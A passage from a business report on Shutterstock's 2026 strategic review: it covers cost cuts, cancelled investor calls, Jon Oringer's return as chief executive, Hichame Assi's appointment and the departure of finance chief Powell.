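With the second-quarter results on 4 August, Powell announced plans to cut annual operating costs by a further $60 million by the end of the year. He listed the company's main strengths as its brand, its licensed library, its data and AI services, Giphy and its ability to generate cash. He didn't mention the video generator. Shutterstock cancelled its call with investors and gave no forecast for the rest of 2026 because of a "pending strategic update", which Powell expected to discuss "in the coming weeks".

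The update didn't come that quickly. In September Shutterstock (2026) appointed three new directors, Timothy Adams, Matthew Salzberg and Michael Thompson. On 29 October Shutterstock (2026) announced that Jon Oringer, its founder, had returned as chief executive, a job he left in 2020. He also remains chairman.

Hichame Assi, who had run Envato since 2020, became Shutterstock's president and chief operating officer. According to AiSeek's *Shutterstock appoints founder Jon Oringer CEO and Hichame Assi president and COO* (2026), Oringer concentrates on long-term strategy and investments, while Assi runs the business day to day. Assi's experience could be useful because Envato also sells a subscription that combines a stock library with AI tools.

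Shutterstock cancelled its third-quarter investor call too, because it was still reviewing its direction. Powell stopped being finance chief on 2 November and left the company on 13 November. Scott Grossman replaced him on an interim basis, with a base salary of $450,000.

By early December, Shutterstock didn't appear to have announced the result of the review or a permanent finance chief. It also hadn't made clear how much it intended to invest in AI video.
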